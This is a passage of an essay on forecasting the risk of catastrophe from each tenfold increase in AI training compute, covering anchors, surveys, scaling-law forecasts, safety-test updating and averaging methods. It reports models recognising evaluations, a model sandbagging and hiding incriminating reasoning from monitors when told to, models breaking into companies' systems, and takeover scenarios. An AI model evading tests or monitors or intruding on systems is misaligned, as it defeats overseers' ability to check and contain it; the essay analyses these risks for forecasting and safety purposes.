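Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to build such a distribution, though for a different threshold. She estimated how much compute would be enough to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she used several biological comparisons. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed that training would need tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. The highest estimate was all the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken roughly 10^23 FLOP. Cotra weighted the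 comparisons and combined them with forecasts of spending, hardware and methods. Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

In a LessWrong comment, a writer who is evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (he mentions that the report's author is his wife) describes the report as spreading probability over about 20 orders of magnitude, which gives around 5 percent for each. He was answering a critic who found it absurd that a sixfold improvement in computers could raise the probability of transformative AI this century from 34 to 52 percent. Christiano showed that the critic had misread the comparison, and that the improvement was almost a thousandfold. The rise therefore works out to about 6 percentage points per order of magnitude. The next four orders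 add about 6.5 points each, so the model's probability is spread roughly evenly over this range.

Multiplying Christiano's 5 percent by a conditional risk of 20 percent gives a per-step risk of 1 percent. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) reports Christiano's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will take over with many or most humans dead. That estimate already allows for the possibility that powerful AI never arrives. If the probability of arrival is about 80 percent, as in Cotra's forecast for 2100, the middle of Christiano's range implies a conditional risk of 15 / 80, or 19 percent, which is close to the 20 percent used here. But in the same period he conjectured a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level. Using 50 percent instead would raise the per-step risk to 2.5 percent.

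A forecaster can also build the conditional risk from smaller parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into a series of conditions. Advanced AI systems that plan must be possible, and people must have strong incentives to build them. Making such systems safe must be much harder than making them merely useful. People must deploy unsafe ones anyway, and those systems must do great damage, escape correction and permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The conditions about feasibility and incentives correspond roughly to crossing the threshold, and the product of the other conditions' probabilities is close to a conditional risk. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns these conditions into an interactive model. One sample set of inputs gives 0.37 percent for a catastrophe by 2070, while the reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted had a median of 9.15 percent.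 The distribution fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in twenty would exceed 27 percent. A few reviewers did not accept the breakdown and gave no usable figure. People who multiply many uncertain numbers often get a small product without noticing how little they know about each factor.

How a safe increase changes the risk of the next one depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the threshold must lie within the next 12 tenfold increases and is equally likely to lie in any of them. The chance that the first increase crosses it is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. If it does not, 11 possibilities remain, and the chance for the second increase is 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The chance for the third is 10 percent, and it keeps rising to 100 percent for the last. Each safe increase raises the risk of the next because the threshold must lie in one of the increases that remain.

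That calculation assumes that people can tell whether they have crossed the threshold. With a conditional risk of 20 percent, a crossing would cause no catastrophe four times out of five, so the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. The risk from the first step is 8.3 percent × 0.2, or 1.67 percent. If people know only that humanity survived that step, the risk from crossing the threshold at the next one rises to just 1.69 percent, and there is a 6.8 percent chance that the world has already crossed it unnoticed. If tests somehow proved that the threshold still lay ahead, the risk from the next step would rise to 1.82 percent.

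Under Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors*, a safe step lowers the probability for the next one, whereas the even spread over 12 steps raises it. Davidson treats growth in compute as a series of trials, each of which might produce human-level AI. Suppose the forecaster gives the first trial a probability of 1 in *k*. In a simple version of the method, the probability for the next trial after *n* failures is 1 / (*k* + *n*). If each tenfold increase is one trial and *k* is 20, the probability for the next increase after the four from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra is 1/24, or 4.2 percent. One more failure would lower it to 4 percent. The probability falls because each failure is a reason to think that the task is harder than expected. The even spread leaves no room for this, because it assumes that the threshold appears by the last step.

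Both assumptions are defensible, but the estimate from trials depends heavily on where the forecaster starts. Someone who begins with a probability of 1 in 2 would now give the next increase a probability of 1/6, or 17 percent. Someone who uses the same starting value but counts ten failures, because she begins with older and smaller models, would give it 8.3 percent. As with the anchors, these are probabilities for advanced AI, so she would still have to multiply them by a conditional risk.

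Cotra's report also shows the danger of a distribution that looks more scientific than it is. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Alexander reports that it has grown about 10.7-fold, largely because better methods made each operation about three times as useful every year. She had expected a yearly gain of about 30 percent from methods. She took that figure mainly from one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When the analyst John Crox put more recent growth figures into Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

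This error matters more for estimating a date than for estimating the risk per increase. Cotra misjudged how quickly developers would move towards the threshold, but her guess about where it lay may still be good. A forecaster who assigns 5 percent to each order of magnitude of effective compute doesn't need to know how long each one takes, but does need to distinguish effective compute from raw compute. At the rates Alexander cites, raw compute grows tenfold in about 22 months, and methods improve about sevenfold in the same time. Together they increase effective compute by nearly two orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about 9 percent. Since the question about 10^28 FLOP excludes dangers that better methods would create within the old limit, only one of those orders of magnitude, or about 5 percent, counts towards the risk of the increase.

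A forecaster who thinks the threshold is near should not use an even spread over 20 or 12 steps. Christiano thought the most plausible criticism of the broad distribution was that someone could look at current systems and conclude that transformative effects are not that far away. His own view has since become much more concentrated. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. With a conditional risk of 20 percent, the risk in that year alone would be 6.7 percent, although training compute would probably grow by less than a factor of ten. The typical mistake in this procedure is to hide this kind of judgement in the choice of range, where readers are less likely to question it than they would a bare 5 percent.

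### Working back from a total

Many people have published a probability for the whole century, and a forecaster can divide it among the increases. She chooses a total *T*, decides how many tenfold increases *n* it covers, and assumes the same risk *r* at each. Humanity survives all of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, so

> *r* = 1 − (1 − *T*)^(1/*n*)

A recent estimate of the total risk comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead organisations or influence thinking in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Assuming each step carries the same risk, the median implies 4.7 percent per step over six steps, or 2.8 percent over ten. Dividing 25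 by 6 would give 4.2 percent, which is slightly too low because the later steps happen only if humanity survives the earlier ones.

This result rests on several assumptions. The first is that all of the risk comes from tenfold increases in training compute. The question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent explained that most of his probability came from the effects of technology more broadly, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Some of the danger from AI also requires no larger training run, so 4.7 percent is probably too high for someone who shares the median view.

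The number of steps is also a guess, since any steps beyond the two expected by 2030 depend on technology that does not yet exist. A forecaster who expects growth to stop after two would have to assign each step a 13 percent risk to reach the same total.

The most doubtful assumption is that each tenfold increase carries the same risk. If the first five increases each carry a 1 percent risk, the sixth must carry about 21 percent to bring the total to 25 percent. Someone who thinks the dangerous increase comes next could reverse the order and assign 21 percent to the one that ends at 10^28 FLOP. The total is the same either way, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing from it about the next increase without also having a view about where the danger threshold lies.

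The risk per step also depends on whose total is used. Half the survey's respondents gave answers between 14 and 50 percent, which over six steps means 2.5 to 10.9 percent per step. The full range, from 5 to 95 percent, means 0.9 to 39 percent. People who think the risk is negligible rarely attend such a weekend meeting, and one reader complained that the organisers had largely invited people who shared a particular outlook. In an earlier forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, or about 1 in 6 million to 7.4 percent per step.

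An estimate of total risk is easier to divide among tenfold increases when it covers a shorter period. Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. If training compute grows 2.4 to 5 times a year, it will increase tenfold roughly four to seven times in a decade. A total risk of 10 percent then comes to about 2.6 percent per increase if there are four, or 1.5 percent if there are seven. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which Axios also cites, has no date. It would give 1.7 to 3.7 percent per increase if spread over six.

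The risk per step depends on which event is being estimated. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Over four equal steps, the risk at each step is about 10 percent for a takeover and about 2.3 percent for a takeover that ends in extinction. The 10 percent figure is the right one for existential catastrophe if a takeover permanently deprives humanity of its prospects.

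### The figures side by side

The rows below can't simply be averaged, because most of them measure different things. Those that give the risk of catastrophe for one tenfold increase range from 1 to 4.7 percent, but each depends on an assumed conditional risk or number of equal steps.

| Source | Figure | Event | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 0.01% | Extinction | A new GPT model | Direct judgement |
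| Greenblatt | 50,000 expected deaths | Any deaths caused by AI | Year, without precautions | Direct judgement |
| Freitas-Groff | 0.01% to 17% | Extinction | Period to 2070 | Reference classes |
| Dickens | At least 0.4% | Irreversible path to everyone's death | Next generation of models | List of possible errors |
| Dickens's list with second factors | 0.08% | Same | Same | Errors multiplied by invented second factors |
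| Christiano on Cotra's report | 5% | Compute becomes enough for transformative AI | Tenfold increase | Spread over 20 steps |
| Same, with 20% conditional risk | 1% | Existential catastrophe | Tenfold increase | Threshold multiplied by conditional risk |
| Even spread over 12 steps | 8.3%, then 9.1% | Crossing the danger threshold | Tenfold increase | Spread over 12 steps |
| Same, with 20% conditional risk | 1.7% | Existential catastrophe | Tenfold increase | Threshold multiplied by conditional risk |
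| Trials, starting at 1 in 20 | 4.2% | Human-level AI | Tenfold increase | Four earlier failures |
| Christiano, November 2026 | 33% | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Year | Direct judgement |
| Carlsmith's reviewers | 9.15% (median) | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Period to 2070 | Chain of conditions |
| Summit survey | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Period to 2100 | Survey of 59 people |
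| Same, over six or ten steps | 4.7% or 2.8% | Same | Tenfold increase | Working back from a total |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | Direct judgement |
| Same, taken as 10% over four to seven steps | 2.6% to 1.5% | Extinction | Tenfold increase | Working back from a total |
| Shlegeris | 35% | AI takeover | Ten years | Direct judgement |

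## Revising the number on evidence about the next model

The first estimates in the previous section use no information about the model that the next tenfold increase will produce. Developers learn about that model gradually, from forecasts before the training run, measurements during it and tests before release. Each result should change the estimate only to the extent that the result is more likely with a dangerous model than with a safe one. But the results developers can predict best would be much the same for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

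### Forecasts before and during training

Developers are best at predicting the training loss, the model's average error, which usually follows a curve of the form

> *L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to smaller runs. If *b* is 0.05, a tenfold increase removes about 11 percent of the error above *L*₀.

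The loss is a much weaker guide to particular abilities because it is an average over all kinds of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that averaging hides changes in individual predictions. A model could become much better at predicting a rare kind of text, such as code that exploits a security flaw, while its average error hardly changes.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when a task needs many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see a jump even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily. This may not explain every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics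 in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites research that attributes some jumps to the scoring method and other research that finds real breaks.

Researchers often predict a task score in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on the second stage and found that it closely fit a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

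Newer methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes one that extrapolates from a series of measurements, so it is most useful once a run is under way. Over 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, 44 percent less than those of the commonly used logistic curves. It ranked the final performance of competing model designs correctly 76.6 percent of the time. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for the amount of text supplied with a task, and reports that its predictions hold over three orders of magnitude in training compute, which gives some support for forecasting one order of magnitude ahead.

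Post-training makes this harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that post-training can substantially change task scores with no change in pre-training compute, so it studies the best performance attainable with a given amount of compute rather than the average. The best performance is also more useful for estimating risk, because the danger depends on what the most skilled user, or the model itself, can get out of the training.

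An average error of two points would be small enough for most purposes if anyone knew which scores meant that a model could take over, but nobody has a curve for that. If a run reaches its predicted loss, the estimate should hardly change, because a dangerous model would probably have reached it too. A run that departs sharply from its forecast is better evidence. It would confirm Dickens's doubt about the curves and should raise the estimate, though the curves can't be used to calculate how much.

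### Measured ability in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so models evaluated on different tests can be compared. Anthropic keeps its own version, which also covers its unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

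METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

This matters a great deal for a forecast by date but less for the risk of a tenfold increase. In the earlier example based on Cotra's report, transformative AI had a 9 percent chance of becoming possible in the time raw compute took to grow tenfold. If total progress became 1.9 times as fast while raw compute grew at the same rate, that chance would rise to about 16 percent, almost entirely because of better methods. The part due to the larger run would still be about 5 percent, and it could fall, because better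 methods might make the existing amount of compute dangerous first.

Many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought they should have made much of it months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He is right in principle, because a report that confirms what a forecaster expected should barely change her estimate, however alarming it is.

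METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

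By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. That month it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) used took an expert eight hours or longer, so a few successes or failures can change a strong model's result considerably. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

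The human times are uncertain too. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in these times could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the value for any one model.

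Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily at greater lengths. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It included much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

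Results from real work are lower as well. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. The comparison isn't exact, because METR and OpenAI tested different models on different work. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result.

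The weak results on judgement are a reason to think that models have not yet reached the threshold that worried Tallinn most, the ability to replace human researchers. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attempt worked.

### Updating on a safety test

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the next model is dangerous, in the sense that it lies beyond the danger threshold. The developer then gives the model a safety test that 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones would pass. These numbers are invented. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives

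> P(dangerous | pass) = (0.05 × 0.3) / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.015 / 0.87 = 1.7 percent

Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous. Fifteen of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones would pass, so a pass would lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 1.7 percent (15 of 870). Of the 130 that fail, 35 would be dangerous, so a failure would raise the estimate to 27 percent. If a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a pass lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.34 percent.

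The result depends on the difference between the two pass rates. If dangerous models also passed 90 percent of the time, 45 of the 900 models that passed would be dangerous, and the estimate would stay at 5 percent. This could happen if dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. If only half of them did this, and so passed as often as safe models, a pass would lower the estimate to 3.4 percent.

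Extra tests help less than they seem to if one weakness affects them all. If the model passed five independent tests like the first, the estimate would fall to about 0.02 percent. But if there is a 20 percent chance that a dangerous model can recognise every test of this kind and pass it, five passes would leave the estimate at 1.1 percent, and no number of further tests of the same kind could bring it below 1 percent. At that point, an evaluator would do better to look for a test the model can't recognise, or a way to examine its goals directly.

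Models recognise tests, but that alone doesn't show that they are hiding anything, since a safe model could notice a test and behave as usual. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that signs of test recognition rose by about 30 percent compared with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had run about 2,300 test sessions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

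OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra offers more direct evidence about hiding. It reports that when testers told the model to underperform deliberately, Astra could do so without detection. Astra can also control its written chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The findings show that a dangerous model could pass some tests, but not how often one would try to.

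The same problem affects the favourable evidence about Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It could have received fewer because it behaved better or because it was better at escaping notice. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the result probably deserves some weight, but less than if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

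### Verdicts in words

Developers turn this evidence into official risk ratings, but these are hard to use in such a calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September, summarises the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity ability, the first of its models to reach that level, and called it "better aligned" than Sol. Neither company attached a probability of catastrophe to these summaries.

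Anthropic's risk rating has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 still rated it "very low", but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used the same words for Claude Fable 5 in July. By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", explaining that recent incidents had made the company less certain.

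A reader can tell that the risk went up but not by how much. Anthropic's estimate rose tenfold if "very low" means 0.1 percent and "low" means 1 percent, but it only doubled if the words mean 1 percent and 2 percent. The risk can also rise while the word stays the same, as the Sonnet 5 rating shows.

The arguments behind the ratings also rely partly on such words. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected bad tendencies that show up across many situations. It supports this with four weaker claims, graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One of the four is based on the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that experience would be less relevant after a tenfold increase in compute.

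METR reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The review is a useful check on Anthropic's reasoning, but it adds little new evidence about the models.

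A yes-or-no verdict can hide how close a case is. In September, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, one of the thresholds in its safety policy. It took a similar position when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. By then, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company's best estimate was that its capability scores were rising 1.88 times as fast as before. When it refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. These scores don't measure AI's contribution directly, but "no" was a very confident answer for such a close case. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

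METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. It gave no probability for this, although it had given a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up of that research. Anthropic had meanwhile finished training a newer internal model, so METR's conclusion did not cover Anthropic's strongest model. The per-step risk includes harm before release, so an estimate of it has to allow for the gap between the model being released and the strongest internal one.

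All of these ratings are compatible with a high estimate for future increases, because a person can consistently believe that today's models pose very little risk and that some model in the next decade will be extremely dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, was an internal reviewer of the 2025 report. For the next tenfold increase, a rating of "low" for current models mainly supports the view that the threshold still lies ahead.

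### The 2026 hacking incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, and that Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents.

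The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to raise the estimate, because a model got into a real company's systems despite its developer's precautions.

It is less clear how much such an incident reveals about a model's goals. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration that gave the model access to the internet. Anthropic made a similar argument to Congress about its incidents and later retreated from it, according to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If a model merely pursued its assigned task on the wrong computers, the incident is stronger evidence of poor containment than of hostile aims. Poor containment would still make any dangerous model more likely to cause a catastrophe.

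On the other hand, people noticed the break-in, and it led to no catastrophe. OpenAI has since isolated its models more strictly and monitors them more closely. Its safety research, measured in documented working weeks, grew by 77 percent between January and September, and the company reports that it grew faster after the incident. In late September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

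These effects can nearly cancel out. Suppose an incident of this kind is twice as likely when the next increase will produce a dangerous model as when it won't. Observing one then raises the estimated chance of a dangerous model from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. If the companies' response halves the conditional risk from 20 to 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe changes only from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. If the response reduces the conditional risk only to 18 percent, the risk of catastrophe rises to 1.7 percent.

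The lack of reported break-ins before July was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Google's model had hacked into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A forecaster who lowered her estimate in June because no break-ins had been reported would have been relying on companies to look for them and report what they found.

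## Averaging a wide range and adding risk over several increases

A forecaster with an estimate for the next tenfold increase still has to work out the total risk over the increases that may follow. On The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn expected five or six more tenfold increases to leave humanity more likely dead than not. That conclusion follows from one reasonable reading of his range of 1 to 50 percent, but not from his 7 percent.

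### The total at 7 percent

Humanity survives a series of increases only if it survives every one of them, so the chances of survival multiply. If the per-step risks are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₙ, then

> total risk = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

If every increase carries the same risk *r*, the total risk over *n* increases is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. At 7 percent, the chance of surviving five increases is 0.93^5, or 69.6 percent, so the total risk is 30.4 percent. The total is 35.3 percent after six increases, 48 percent after nine, and 51.6 percent after ten.

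The total risk would reach one half at the fifth increase if each increase carried a risk of 12.9 percent, or at the sixth if each carried 10.9 percent. Tallinn's conclusion therefore holds only if each increase carries a risk of roughly 11 to 13 percent.

The total can also mislead readers about what a single decision achieves. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who calculate the value of reducing existential risk often focus on the cumulative risk when they should look at the risk in each period. For example, a safety measure that halves the risk of the next increase, from 7 to 3.5 percent, lowers the total over six increases only from 35.3 to 32.9 percent, because the other five increases still carry a 7 percent risk each.

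### Which average to use

The geometric mean that Tallinn used is a natural midpoint when one end of the range is 50 times the other, since it is about seven times the bottom and a seventh of the top. But applying it to the chances of both death and survival gives figures that don't add up to 100 percent. The same range implies a 50 to 99 percent chance that humanity survives the increase, and the geometric mean of those figures is 70.4 percent. Adding the 7.1 percent chance of death gives a total of about 77 percent.

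Suppose Tallinn thought the risk was equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. Out of 200 worlds like ours, 100 would face the lower risk, and one of them would end in disaster. The other 100 would face the higher risk, and 50 of them would end in disaster. That makes 51 of the 200, or 25.5 percent, which is the arithmetic mean of the two risks. The arithmetic mean is the right average when one person is uncertain which risk is the true one.

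He presumably didn't put all his belief at the two ends, however. He might have thought that the risk was as likely to lie between 1 and 2 percent as between 25 and 50 percent, which would spread his belief evenly on a logarithmic scale. For a range from *a* to *b*, the arithmetic mean of such a spread is

> mean = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b* / *a*) = 0.49 / ln 50 = 12.5 percent

Half of this belief lies below 7 percent, so Tallinn's figure is the median. The lower half averages 3.1 percent and the upper half 21.9 percent, so the mean is well above the median. An even spread on an ordinary scale would again give a mean of 25.5 percent, but it would put more than four fifths of the belief above 10 percent. That seems too pessimistic for someone who summarises his view as 7 percent.

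The *geometric mean of odds* is a common alternative. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so Tallinn's range runs from 1:99 to 1:1. The geometric mean of those odds is about 1:10, a probability of 9.1 percent. Unlike the geometric mean of probabilities, this method gives probabilities of death and survival that add up to 100 percent.

This average works well for combining forecasts from several people who have each considered all their evidence. On 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The advantage is small, and most of those questions weren't about extinction. One extreme forecast can also dominate the result. If one expert puts a risk at 10 percent and another at one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in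 100,000, while the arithmetic mean gives 5 percent. An expert can easily reach one in a billion through a mistake in a model, and the geometric mean would then be far too reassuring.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with an example much like Tallinn's. Someone would bet on an event at odds implying a 1 percent chance and against it at odds implying a 10 percent chance, but would not bet at odds in between. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2 percent.

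The choice mattered much more in the dispute over Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its estimates of AI risk. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six conditions based on Carlsmith's. Bates then generated thousands of artificial forecasts by computer, picking one person's answer to each question at random and multiplying the six answers. About a third of the results were below 1 percent, and 7.6 percent were above 35 percent. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent. Bates concluded that people had been overestimating the risk because they tend to miss that a product of six probabilities is small whenever any one of them is small.

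Readers objected to the use of the geometric mean of odds, which gave the headline figure of 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65 percent, six times as high. If there is a 7.6 percent chance that the risk is above 35 percent, that alone contributes at least 2.7 percentage points, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6 percent. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions gives 9.74 percent without any simulation, which suggests that the headline figure was low because of the choice of average. It also depended on a few very low answers, since the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7 percent when Bates left out the lowest tenth.

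One critic described a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, with a chance of winning that is equally likely to be 1 percent or 49 percent. The average chance of winning is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent, and someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but cared more about the spread of possible risks than about any average. Suppose a house has a 50 percent chance of fire each year if a bad electrician wired it, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. An owner who might put the overall chance at 10 percent would still be sensible to find out who did the wiring. For Tallinn's range, the total risk after six increases would be 5.9 percent if the true risk were 1 percent each time, and 98.4 percent if it were 50 percent. Evidence that ruled out one end of the range would be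 more useful than a better way of averaging. Until that evidence exists, anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs an overall probability, and the arithmetic mean is the right choice.

### One unknown risk or a new one each time

The total also depends on whether the increases share the same unknown risk. If each has its own risk, unrelated to the others, the forecaster can use the mean of 12.5 percent in the formula at every step. This might be the case if every new model brings different unforeseen abilities. The total is then 48.8 percent after five increases and 55.2 percent after six, so Tallinn's "5 or 6" is about right under this assumption.

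Now suppose that a single fact, such as how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, fixes the same risk for every increase. The forecaster has to work out the chance of survival for each possible value of *r* and average the results:

> total risk = 1 − average of (1 − *r*)^*n*

For a belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from *a* to *b*, the average is

> (1 / ln(*b* / *a*)) × ∫ (1 − *r*)^*n* / *r* d*r*, with *r* running from *a* to *b*

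With Tallinn's range, the total is 39.5 percent after five increases and 43.4 percent after six, and it passes one half at the ninth.

A simpler example shows why a shared risk lowers the total risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 24 percent, which also averages 12.5 percent. If it stays the same for six increases, 94 percent of worlds with the low risk survive and 19 percent of worlds with the high risk do, so overall survival is 57 percent. If the risk is instead chosen independently for each increase, almost every world faces the high risk at some point, and only 45 percent survive all six.

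| How the forecaster treats the range of 1 to 50 percent | First increase | After two | After five | After six | Passes one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% each time (geometric mean, rounded) | 7% | 13.5% | 30.4% | 35.3% | Tenth |
| 9.1% each time (geometric mean of odds) | 9.1% | 17.4% | 38.0% | 43.7% | Eighth |
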